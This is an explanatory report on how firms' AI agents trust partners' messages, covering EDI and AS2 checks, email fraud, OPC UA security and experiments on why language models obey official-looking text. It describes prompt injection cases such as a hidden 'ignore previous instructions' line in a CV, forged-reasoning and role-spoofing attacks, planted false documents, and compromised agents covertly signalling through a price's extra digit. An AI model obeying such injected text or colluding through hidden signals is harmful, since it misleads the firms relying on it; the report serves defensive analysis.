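# Trust between firms' AI agents: why a well-formed message from a known partner is accepted without verification

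## What does a firm take on trust when its agent accepts a partner's message?

Companies that trade with each other routinely exchange messages about orders, quotes, delivery dates and changes to production schedules. For decades, people or fixed programs handled these messages, but firms are now giving part of this work to AI agents. In a small but growing share of cases, the buyer and the seller each use an agent, and neither firm controls the other's. When a firm's agent acts on a message from its counterparty (the other firm in the deal) without checking it, the firm takes several things on trust at once.

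An agent is software built on a language model that reads messages, decides what to do about them and acts, with little or no human review. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". The language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Other software connects the model to the firm's order book or production plan and runs the commands the model outputs.

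### A schedule change for castings

A car-parts maker buys castings, or metal parts formed in a mould, from a supplier. Its agent sends the supplier's agent a schedule change: weekly demand for one casting rises from 10,000 units to 14,000, and the plant manager has approved the rise. The message is structured, meaning it follows an agreed machine-readable format with named fields for buyer, part number, old quantity, new quantity, start date and remarks. Every field holds the right kind of value.

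If the supplier's agent accepts the message, the supplier buys metal, books furnace time and perhaps adds a shift to make 4,000 more castings a week. If the car-parts maker still needs only 10,000 castings a week, the surplus grows by 4,000 every week until somebody notices.

A conventional program would process the message field by field. It would look up the part number, check that the new quantity is a whole number, perhaps compare the increase with a limit a programmer had set, and write 14,000 into the production plan. It would store the remark about the plant manager or discard it. A false number could fool such a program fairly easily, but no wording in the remarks field could change what it does with the quantity.

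A language model receives the same message as a run of text. The supplier's own instructions to its agent, the field names, the numbers and the remark form one sequence, and the model predicts what should follow. David C compares this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can give a database its commands and a user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such division; in his words, "there is only ever 'next token'".

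Firms want agents partly because an agent can plan around a remark such as "only until the second line reopens", which a fixed program can't interpret. But an agent may also base its decision partly on a remark nobody has verified. Agreed formats do help with accuracy. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, Holland, who runs the sourcing software company Keelvar, rejects the idea that language models make structured data unnecessary, because agents working at scale need precision. A good format lets the supplier's agent read 14,000 correctly, but it doesn't show whether 14,000 is the right number.

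### Five questions about the message

Before acting on the message, the supplier could ask five questions about it. The message can fail any one of them and pass the others.

- Who sent it? The answer is the message's origin. Suppose the car-parts maker has asked a planning contractor to pass on the increase, and the contractor sends it under the car-parts maker's name. The increase is real and the contractor had permission to request it, so no harm follows this time. But a supplier that lets this message in would let in a stranger's too.
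- Did anything change on the way? A message has integrity if nothing has altered it since it left the sender. The car-parts maker's agent may have written 10,400, a modest and properly approved rise, and a faulty converter between the two firms' systems may have swapped two digits.
- Is it new? This is freshness. A genuine message from March can arrive again in September, because a server resent it or because someone kept a copy and replayed it. In March it was true and the sender had permission to send it. By September demand has fallen back to 10,000, and the second copy pushes production up again.
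- Did the sender have permission to ask? Authority is the sender's permission from its own firm to make this request on these terms. Demand may really be rising and the plant manager may really have approved, while the car-parts maker's rules require the purchasing director to agree to any change above 20%. Nobody asked her.
- Are its statements true? A claim is a statement of fact inside the message. The car-parts maker may allow its agent to change schedules by up to half on its own, which settles authority. The agent can still send 14,000 when the plant needs 10,000.

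The remark about the plant manager is a claim about authority made by the party whose authority is in question, but it is easy to mistake for authority itself. Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Trustworthy Agent Network*: a chat message that asks for an urgent transfer of $480,000 to an "updated vendor account" and says the chief financial officer has pre-approved it. They observe that rules on format and identity can ensure that a message is well formed and correctly attributed, yet still let a harmful instruction through.

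Current practice is strongest on the first two questions. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, systems often rely on account credentials or on digital signatures, which are codes that let a receiver check who sent a message and whether it has been altered. Neither shows how much the agent's owner has authorised it to do. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, goes further and reports that a supplier cannot verify whether an ordering agent is legitimate, within its limits or impersonating a real buyer. That seems too strong for established partners, since a signature or a login can rule out many impostors, but it is about right that the supplier cannot check the agent's limits.

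The two claims in the castings message also differ. The plant manager's approval is recorded somewhere inside the car-parts maker. The demand figure is a forecast that the buyer knows more about than the supplier does, and the supplier cannot check it from its own books. Researchers treat this gap as a standard feature of supply-chain bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), for example, tested negotiating agents on a model in which the buyer has private information about demand.

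### Four ways the message can be false

If the true figure is still 10,000, the message may have come from an impostor who has no connection to the car-parts maker but has copied the maker's name and format.

The message may also come from the car-parts maker's real agent after an outsider has hijacked it. The attacker needs no password, only a way to plant instructions in text that the model will read, which is known as prompt injection. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. A line in an email or a spreadsheet could likewise lead the car-parts maker's agent to raise its castings order, and the request would go out through the usual channel with the usual credentials. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans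 Can’t* (2026) describes a research competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which a high-scoring entry called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their private negotiating positions.

The third possibility is that there is no attacker and the car-parts maker's agent makes an honest mistake, such as reading a figure from a cancelled plan or from the wrong row. How often agents make mistakes depends heavily on the model. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models over quantity and payment, deliberately leaving out the approval rules and cost checks that firms put around such systems. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. But Liang and Xu gave every agent correct information about costs, payoffs and the range of possible demand.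 A very capable agent that finds a wrong number in its own firm's records may still pass it on.

Finally, the car-parts maker may be lying. A buyer that fears a shortage has a reason to overstate its needs in order to reserve capacity, and its agent then sends exactly what its owner wants.

| What happened | Origin | Integrity | Freshness | Authority | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fail |
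| Hijacked agent | Passes | Passes | Passes | Looks valid, but nobody at the firm wanted the change | Fail |
| Honest mistake | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fail |
| Deliberate lie | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fail |

A perfect check of origin, integrity and freshness would catch only the impostor. The bottom two rows are identical, so the supplier cannot tell a mistake from a lie by examining the message, although it would want to respond to them very differently.

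### Why it matters that another firm owns the sender

If one company owned both agents, an engineer could open the sending agent's log, find the document that the 14,000 came from, correct the agent's instructions and run it again. The castings supplier cannot inspect the car-parts maker's agent or change its settings, so it can only ask the car-parts maker to correct a fault.

*Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents from different organisations often have no common authority to vouch for their identities and credentials. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and contracts or privacy rules may forbid sharing them. The agents' owners also have different goals. One of the paper's hypothetical attacks uses ordinary purchase orders. A compromised purchasing agent at one firm writes a unit price as 12.450 instead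 of 12.45. The extra zero secretly signals an inventory agent at another firm to overstate how much safety stock it needs, which benefits a third company. Each order passes format validation, and neither firm's auditor has the evidence from both sides.

A firm cannot close this gap by testing its own agent more thoroughly. As Yao and colleagues put it, trust does not automatically compose. Two agents that each behave well in their owners' tests can still produce a bad result together, and no one has tested the pair.

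In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action, which suggests that NIST did not regard the matter as settled. They proposed to start with the easier case of agents inside an enterprise, where the owner has more control and visibility, and to leave "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the first effort. A long-standing customer would not ordinarily be called an untrusted source, but its agent is just as far outside the supplier's control as a stranger's.

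Still, suspicion has drawbacks. *Sharing is caring* (2026), a study of data sharing between supply-chain agents, cites earlier research in which trust supported cooperation between supply-chain partners, while distrust could raise inventories and cut profits. If the increase is genuine and the supplier delays acting on it, the car-parts maker runs 4,000 castings short each week.

### How far firms' agents already deal with each other

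In the best-known deployment, software negotiates with people. Pactum sells agents that negotiate with suppliers for large buyers, and Walmart was its first client. Pactum's chief executive told Procurement Magazine (2026) that the company built its first chat interface before the era of large language models. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, describes a chatbot that negotiates with human suppliers. Walmart introduced it because about a fifth of its suppliers had signed standard terms that often went unnegotiated. Pactum has said that Walmart used its software to negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Pactum's customers have since grown to more than 50 large companies with $55 billion of spending under management, according to its *Enterprise procurement,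 already autonomous*. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that Maersk and Vodafone were also running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms.

Pactum's clients set the limits and approvals. Within those limits, people tend to review less over time. For example, CPOstrategy's *How Ahold Delhaize USA and Pactum are bringing agentic AI* (2026) describes the grocery group as starting with human review and expecting to adjust it as its confidence builds.

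Freight is closer to the castings supplier's position. C.H. Robinson (2025), a logistics company, reported that its orders agent reads the shipping requests that customers email, including attachments, and builds an order from each in about 90 seconds. The agent was processing 5,500 truckload orders a day. By March 2026 the company had hundreds of connected agents working across its operations (C.H. Robinson, 2026). Trucks move based on a language model's reading of a partner's email, whether a person or a program wrote that email.

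The best figures on purchases with agents on both sides come from Holland and cover only Keelvar's own platform. In December 2025, 74 purchasing events there involved a buyer's agent and at least one supplier's bidding agent. In July 2026 there were 1,420, about 8% of that month's events. July was unusually strong, at nearly triple June's count, and the three-month average was 668. The growth is in spot freight, parcels, packaging reorders and similar purchases where a formula sets the price. Suppliers encode the formula in advance, and their agents apply it to each request. Many of these bidders may therefore be closer to a fixed program than to an agent that weighs a remark about a plant manager.

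Common technical standards are spreading as well. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents of different firms find each other and exchange tasks. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that it is in production use in supply chains and other fields. Support for a protocol is only a rough measure of trade between firms, though. For example, Schifter's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) describes a working system whose agents all serve one company's internal assistant.

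The very large numbers are forecasts. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026), an investor's analysis, cites two from research firms. Gartner expects that by 2028 agents will stand between buyer and seller in 90% of business purchasing, worth $15 trillion, and Forrester forecast that one in five business sellers would face agent-led quote negotiations during 2026. Holland predicts that more than half of the events on his platform will have agents on both sides by the end of 2027. Activant Capital thinks Gartner's date may be too early. In September 2026 it judged that the seller's half of the market was still mostly missing, in particular an agent that can answer a buyer's agent with a counteroffer.

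## How have firms checked messages from known trading partners?

Firms let computers act on each other's orders long before language models existed, by settling most questions of trust in advance. In electronic data interchange (EDI), firms' computers exchange business documents in standard formats. North American firms mostly use X12, and firms elsewhere often use the United Nations' EDIFACT. Each standard fixes the order and meaning of every field. In X12, a purchase order is document type 850, an invoice is an 810, and a planning schedule, which the car-parts maker would send its castings supplier, is an 830.

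### One schedule change, sent by EDI

The two firms start with a trading-partner agreement. It lists the documents they will exchange, the identifiers they will use for each other and the addresses for the files. It usually also settles how far a schedule binds the buyer. Car-industry buyers commonly commit to pay for the finished parts scheduled for the next few weeks and for raw material somewhat further ahead, and treat everything later as a forecast. For the weeks the buyer has to pay for, the castings supplier can accept a figure of 14,000 without knowing whether it is right.

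The car-parts maker's planning system then writes the schedule. The new quantity is on one line, `FST*14000*C*W*20260907`, which means 14,000 units, firm, weekly, from 7 September 2026. The file travels directly over the internet or through a value-added network, a commercial service that works like a set of mailboxes for its subscribers.

When the file arrives, the supplier's translation software compares it with the standard and sends back a functional acknowledgement (a 997 in X12, a CONTRL message in EDIFACT). This marks the document as accepted, accepted with errors or rejected, and can identify the faulty field. The software rejects the schedule if somebody has typed the letter O for the zeros in 14,000, but accepts it if they have typed 140,000 by mistake, because that is a valid number. X12 explicitly limits the 997 to syntax, so it doesn't cover what the data mean.

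The seller can also answer a purchase order with a separate business reply, the 855, to accept, refuse or change the terms. Accepting commits the seller to the deal, but it doesn't show that the buyer needed the goods or that anyone at the buyer had approved the order.

### What AS2 adds

*MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP* (Moberg and Drummond, 2005) specifies AS2 (Applicability Statement 2), a way to protect these files when firms send them over the web. In the full version, the car-parts maker's software signs the schedule with a secret key, encrypts it for the supplier and requests a signed receipt. The supplier's software decrypts the file, verifies the signature and returns a receipt containing a short fingerprint computed from what it received. If this matches the fingerprint of what the car-parts maker sent, the car-parts maker has evidence that the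 supplier received exactly this file, and the supplier would find that hard to deny later.

AS2 can establish well who sent a message and whether it was altered in transit. It also recommends that receivers detect duplicates by message or transaction number, which deals with most replays. It does not check whether the message was authorized or whether its claims are true. A sender's file server signs whatever the planning system passes to it, including a schedule based on the wrong row of data.

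A sample receipt in the AS2 specification includes a warning that there is "no guarantee" that the file was syntactically correct or that it reached the program meant to process it. A sender therefore needs the AS2 receipt to know whether its order arrived, the 997 to know whether it was readable, and the 855 to know whether it was acceptable.

Partners can also use much less than the full version. Moberg and Drummond list twelve combinations of encryption, signatures and receipts, and only the last provides every protection. Partners exchange keys when they set up the relationship, and may vouch for their own certificates (the files that tie a public key to a name) instead of using an outside authority. Because they have already established trust, the software doesn't have to check during each exchange that a web server's certificate matches its address. The specification also defines a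 status, "authentication-failed, processing continued", for partners who have agreed to keep trading when the sender's identity check fails and reconcile their records later. This can be reasonable because a stopped production line can cost more than a doubtful order that the two firms have to sort out.

Firms still depend on AS2, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is drafting a replacement for the 2005 text. According to the IETF's *Electronic Data Interchange-Internet Integration (ediint) Internet Drafts* (2026), AS2 "remains foundational in numerous production environments", and the group plans to request publication of the replacement in April 2027. The group's work covers newer encryption, certificate validation, and clearer receipts and error messages, but leaves firms to determine whether an order is authorised or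 true.

### The controls around the format

Firms have long known that a valid file can contain a bad order or a false invoice, so their purchasing and accounts departments add their own checks, four of which are especially common.

- An approved-supplier list stops orders and payments to firms that nobody has vetted. Vetting typically covers the company's registration, tax number and bank account. Sellers keep similar records of customers and their credit limits. Such a list keeps strangers out, but the car-parts maker is already on the castings supplier's list, so any message that appears to come from it gets through.
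- Three-way matching compares the order, the record of what arrived and the invoice. If the car-parts maker ordered 10,000 castings, its warehouse counted 9,600 and the invoice is for 10,000, the accounts department holds the payment. The check is strong because purchasing, the warehouse and the supplier each wrote one of the records. But if a hijacked agent orders 14,000 castings, the supplier ships 14,000 and bills for 14,000, all three agree. The match also comes too late for the supplier, which has to decide whether to make the castings before there is any delivery to count.
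- Tolerance limits let small differences through and send large ones to a person. With a limit of 20%, the castings supplier's system would stop the rise from 10,000 to 14,000, which is 40%. It could miss the same rise in two steps. An increase of 19% gives 11,900, and a further 19% gives 14,161. To catch this, the system has to measure each change against a fixed starting point instead of the latest figure.
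- A call-back confirms a change of bank details by telephone, using a number the firm already has on file. The stored number matters because a fraudster who writes the message can put any number in it.

Unlike the other three, the call-back gets new information from the partner, through a channel that the message's author may not control. It could also catch a false schedule, but firms mostly use it for payments, where a single message can redirect a large sum.

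### When a trusted partner's mailbox is in someone else's hands

Business email compromise is a fraud in which a criminal poses as a business contact by email, often to redirect a payment to a new bank account. Some fraudsters write from a lookalike address. Others break into the contact's real account, where they can read past correspondence, wait for a genuine invoice to fall due and imitate the contact's style. A message from the real account passes a check of its origin because it does come from the partner's mail system, and a message from a partner's hijacked AI agent would pass for the same reason.

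The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which is based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts the losses at $3.05 billion in 2025, from 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 per complaint. Reported losses have been fairly steady, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. In 2025, only investment fraud cost victims more. These totals exclude unreported losses, and they combine hijacked accounts with lookalike addresses, and manufacturers with home buyers.

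In 2018, a US appeals court decided *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, an insurance dispute over payments to a fraudster who had posed as a supplier. American Tooling Center, a Michigan company that makes tooling for the car industry, had subcontracted work to a Chinese firm, YiFeng. In March 2015 it emailed YiFeng to ask for outstanding invoices. Someone intercepted the email, replied as a YiFeng employee from a lookalike address and asked for payment into a different account. American Tooling Center checked that YiFeng had reached the agreed production milestones, as it normally did before paying, and sent the fraudster about $834,000 in several transfers. Checking the milestones couldn't expose the fraud because the company really did owe YiFeng for the work, but calling YiFeng about the new account probably would have exposed it.

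In one case in the FBI's report, a bank caught a fraudulent transfer that a city's own payment checks had let through. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received a compromised email, apparently from a title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen. In April a city government in Oregon was tricked into sending over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

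Banks can sometimes recover money in this way. The FBI's recovery team intervened in 3,900 frauds of various kinds in 2025 and helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. A false production schedule is harder to undo, because the castings supplier can melt down surplus castings but can't recover the furnace time.

### Certificates on the factory floor

Machines in a plant also act on messages from known partners, usually with no clerk in between. OPC UA is a standard that lets controllers, sensors and plant software from different makers exchange readings and commands. It came out in 2008 with built-in security features, which many older industrial protocols lacked.

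*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller et al., 2020) describes how an OPC UA connection starts. A client, such as a monitoring program, asks a server, such as a furnace controller, for a list of ways to connect. Each option has one of three security modes: None, Sign (which protects origin and integrity) or SignAndEncrypt (which also keeps the contents secret). For a secure connection, the two sides exchange certificates. Each should then check that the other's certificate, or the authority that issued it, is on its trust list, and refuse the connection if neither is. Finally, the client logs in with a password, a certificate or a token, or anonymously if the server allows it.

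OPC UA's security features can establish which machine sent a message if they are switched on and set up properly. Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the internet weekly for seven months and found configuration faults on 92% of the 1,114 OPC UA servers in their final scan. About 24% offered only the security mode None, and 44% gave anyone access without a login. One manufacturer's certificate appeared on 385 devices across 24 networks, so someone who extracted the secret key from one device could probably impersonate the others. The researchers told the manufacturer, which sent its customers security advice, but three months later they saw no change in how the devices were configured.

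More recent figures are no better. Pinto's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* reports that the security company Bitsight found 14,220 exposed devices between June 2024 and June 2025. About 52% allowed anonymous access. Of the 11,206 that listed their security modes, 80% accepted the mode None and 29% offered no other. Some of the devices may be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Both scans also cover only machines left reachable from the open internet, which manufacturers advise against. These machines may well be less secure than average, and the figures can't be applied to machines inside closed plant networks.

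The products themselves are also a cause, along with careless owners. In *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol*, Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer (2021) studied 48 products and software libraries and found security problems in 38. Seven didn't support the standard's security features at all, and 31 supported them only partly. In one test, the researchers set up a fake server with a certificate that wasn't on the client's trust list. Clients should have ended the connection, but vulnerable ones continued, encrypted the traffic and could be made to give the fake server a user's password.

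*An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026) mentions performance and compatibility with other equipment as practical reasons for leaving the checks off. The problem extends well beyond OPC UA. In February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, yet many operators still use old ones without basic authentication. Firms that connect their agents to each other will face similar pressure to get the connection working first and secure it later.

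### What survives when agents take over

Suppose the castings supplier replaces both its order clerk and its fixed order program with an agent. AS2 works as before, since signatures and receipts don't depend on who or what wrote the file. But the format check may become weaker. A fixed program rejects a quantity with letters in it, so the buyer has to send a corrected file, while an agent may guess that the buyer meant 14,000 and process the order. If the agent also accepts changes by email, the sender can avoid the format check.

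Approved-partner lists and tolerance limits still work if an ordinary program enforces them after the agent decides. The agent can then propose 14,000, but it can't raise the 20% limit, however persuasive the remark about the plant manager is. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model receives both the limit and the remark as text, so the remark can affect whether the model applies the limit. In SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, Banerjee, the technology chief of a security company, also recommends automatically revoking an agent's access when it behaves abnormally. His company has an interest in this market, but the case for keeping hard limits outside the model doesn't depend on its products.

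Three-way matching depends on different people or systems writing the records. If the car-parts maker lets one agent place orders, record deliveries and approve invoices, a single error can end up in all three records, and they will match. The check keeps most of its value if a person or a scanner records the warehouse count and the agent can't overwrite it.

The clerk's own knowledge is the easiest control to lose, because nobody wrote it down as a control. A clerk who has dealt with the car-parts maker for years may know that its second production line is closed for repairs, and so find a figure of 14,000 suspicious. An agent could use the same fact, but only if somebody records it where the agent will look. Clerks miss some fraud, as the fraud figures show, but they sometimes doubt a message and phone to check.

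That call is useful as long as the person who answers has another way of knowing the truth. If an agent answers the car-parts maker's phone and reads the same wrong row in the plan, the supplier will hear 14,000 again. Calling about every message would also take too long. C.H. Robinson's agent processes 5,500 truckload orders a day, and confirming each one in a five-minute call would take about 458 hours, or 57 full-time shifts. Firms can realistically call only about the few messages that would do the most damage if false, such as a new bank account or a 40% jump in a production schedule.

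## Why does an official-looking message persuade a language model?

The weight an agent gives to a remark such as "the plant manager has approved this" depends on its language model. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models judge a text partly by features its writer controls, such as style, layout and the titles it mentions. A model may therefore obey an instruction that the writer had no right to give, or accept a false statement as fact. A castings supplier's agent that raises production to 14,000 could be doing either.

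### One stream of text with labels

The software around a model divides its stream of text into roles. In the supplier's agent, the system role holds the supplier's standing instructions, the user role holds requests from its staff, and the tool role holds material from outside, such as a file or an incoming message. The model's reasoning and its answers have their own roles. The software labels the start of each part with its role, using special markers that ordinary text can't contain, so a customer who types a copy of a marker only produces characters that look like one.

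Developers train models to rank these roles. Standing instructions outrank user requests, and the model should treat tool text as information, never as instructions. The car-parts maker's schedule change should arrive as tool text. But a developer might give it the user role because it comes from someone who wants something done, and the model would then treat the customer's request as if it came from its own firm's staff.

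Even when an order is correctly labeled as tool content, the model still has to infer how much weight the quantity, the date and the remark each deserve. It can't disregard everything in the tool role, because customers' orders are supposed to change the supplier's plans.

### When style and label conflict

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models often infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when the text is labeled as coming from someone else. They call this role confusion.

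They measured it with probes. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and a probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, in this case the token's role. To train the probe, the researchers took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different role labels in turn. The words were identical every time, so the probe could learn only how the label changed the model's internal state. In ordinary conversations, text with a user label nearly always sounds like a user too, so the probe could have learned the style instead. For any new token, the probe gives a probability for each role.

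They first tried this on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation under the user label, so the wrong label made almost no difference.

In a larger test of 200 conversations and four models, Ye and colleagues placed text that sounded like a user's request under the tool label, as happens when an attacker hides a command in a web page. The probes still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88% and never gave the tool role more than 20%.

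To see whether this confusion affects behaviour, the researchers designed an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. Models normally act on their reasoning without questioning it, so they also act on outside text that passes for it. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of a set of harmful requests when the requests were sent alone, but with about 60% when forged reasoning was added. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep each argument but remove the phrasing typical of the target model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered far less, as forgeries with openly absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

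The researchers also ran 1,000 trials with an agent that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command's purpose the same but varied the text around it, including the speaker it was attributed to. They then ranked the trials by how strongly the probe identified the command as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Plainly attributing the command to the user was very effective at raising the probe's score, as the 24% of wordings that did this accounted for all of the top 5%.

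These trials show that role confusion predicts whether an attack will work, but they are weaker evidence that it is the only cause. Wording that makes a command sound like the user's may also make it more convincing in other ways. The probes covered only four models, none of them among the largest.

### What newer models do

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models rely on structure as well as style, where structure means formatting that resembles the boundary between two messages. Attacks that faked both fooled every model they tested. Claude Opus 5, for example, carried out 28.6% of a set of malicious tasks when the user asked for them directly and 29.7% when the requests were hidden in data from a tool, so the hidden requests had about as much authority as the user's own. The test favoured the attacker because the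 planted text could contain any characters, some of which a firm's software could filter out.

A model could identify every role correctly by looking back to the last genuine marker. But in ordinary training data, style and layout nearly always agree with the markers, so a model that relies on style or layout does just as well in training and is not corrected. Training a model to ignore one cue can also leave it relying on another. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist attacks based on content and style, it was still vulnerable to attacks based on structure.

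*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes an experiment that separated a phrase's role from its formatting. The phrase was either an instruction or data to work on, and each could appear with or without quotation marks. A probe could distinguish instructions from data even when the formatting was misleading, scoring about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that models often hold the information about a text's role but don't reliably act on it. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundaries between roles dissolve inside the model is probably too strong.

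### False facts in an official form

A message can also do damage without a hidden command. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a report. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents to support it. The documents came in four styles and named institutions of high, medium or low authority as their source.

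Their measure, the false-conclusion adoption rate, is the percentage of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. Reports that only mention, quote or rebut it don't count. Across six combinations of agent software and model, the rate was 0% with no planted documents and averaged 54.7% with one. The researchers used three documents per task to compare style and authority, and repeated those comparisons on Google's Gemini Deep Research.

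| Planted documents | Average of the six combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, style of a research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| High authority, style of a blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, style of a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, style of a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Medium authority, style of a research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, style of a research paper | 46.2% | 8% |

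In the six combinations, changing the style from a paper to a post lowered adoption by 23.5 percentage points, while changing the institution from high to low authority lowered it by 14.8. Style doesn't always have the larger effect, however. In Gemini Deep Research, the drop was 46 points for authority and 26 for style. The style comparison is also harder to interpret than the one with forged reasoning, because a document written as a paper probably contains more apparent detail than a post, and a careful reader might give that detail some weight too.

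A model could reject a misleading document when its only task was to check it, and still adopt the document's conclusion during a longer job. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading, and three of those models also ran the research agents. Telling the agents to treat information as unverified until they had corroborated it helped somewhat. In one of the two agent programs, it cut the adoption rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

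Timing mattered even more than style. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the false documents arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, probably because no further research could displace them. An agent that handles orders may be closer to the late-arrival case, since it often acts soon after a message arrives.

Even one word in front of a statement can greatly change how often a model accepts it. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) gave models 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a statement that a particular wrong option was the answer, and varied only the label in front of the statement. Without the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly. With it, the model chose the suggested wrong answer 95.6% of the time under the label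 "Instruction", 80.2% under "Reference", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% under "Example".

The ranking of these labels varies between models. Llama-3-8B, a small, older model, adopted the wrong answer 88.4% of the time under "Zorple", a word the researchers had made up, and 85.4% under "Instruction". But "Example" had the lowest rate in all four models tested. The effect also depended on the task. On arithmetic problems, where the model had to work out the answer itself, adoption fell to nearly zero.

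### Titles and expert labels

The remark in the castings order also mentions someone senior. Experiments on rank and expertise have mostly found smaller effects than experiments on style or labels.

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and contract law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. The other assistant was anonymous in one version and a specialist in the field in another. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers after the anonymous disagreement and 16.9% after the specialist's.

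In the cleanest comparison, both sources gave the same two-sentence argument, and only the description of the source differed. The expert label raised the share of reversed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models, and by a pooled 2.0 points in four newer ones. In the main test, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed fewer answers when the disagreeing source was labeled an expert, and was more accurate as a result.

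Disagreement itself can do more harm than the title attached to it, and Tang and Lin show why with some simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, and objections from a partner lead it to reverse 5% of those. It loses 45 correct decisions. To make up for them it has to correct 45 of its 100 wrong decisions, so it has to be nine times as willing to change a wrong decision as a right one. In general, if a share *a* of the first answers is correct, revising them improves accuracy only when

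(rate of reversing wrong answers) ÷ (rate of reversing correct answers) > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

Only Claude Opus 4.8 met this standard when the disagreement came from an expert. If the castings supplier's agent usually makes good decisions, letting a customer's agent argue with it could easily make those decisions worse.

Formal rank seems to persuade language models less than expertise does. In Choi, Kwon and colleagues' *Belief in Authority* (2026), two agents discussed over 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One had the role "General Public" and the other had one of nine authoritative roles. On one set of texts, the "General Public" agent running on GPT-4o moved towards the other agent's first verdict by less than 3 percentage points on average when that agent held a formal position, such as Judge or Management. It moved by more than 7 points when the other agent was an expert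 or a figure such as a mentor or leader.

The researchers then took conversations between two "General Public" agents and changed only the second agent's title. The two had initially agreed on 91.3% of the texts, but initial agreement fell to 53.8% when the second agent became a Judge. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents in authoritative roles hold firm, while ordinary agents are flexible but aren't actively deferring. A sender has no chance to hold firm when it sends a single schedule change, but it does in a negotiation, where the car-parts maker could tell its agent to act as a senior purchasing director.

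Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, studied 14 pairs of roles, including manager and employee. In six models, attempts at persuasion succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when the higher-ranking agent made them. For GPT-5, the success rate rose from 15.7% to 18.2%. The effect was generally smaller in larger models. On this evidence, the plant manager's title alone would probably sway a strong model only slightly.

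### From experiments to orders between firms

None of these studies used orders between firms, so their percentages don't show how often a supplier's agent would accept a false schedule change. In most of the tests of belief, the planted statement was always false, so accepting it was always an error. But most schedule changes from an established customer are presumably genuine, and an agent that rejected them all would be useless.

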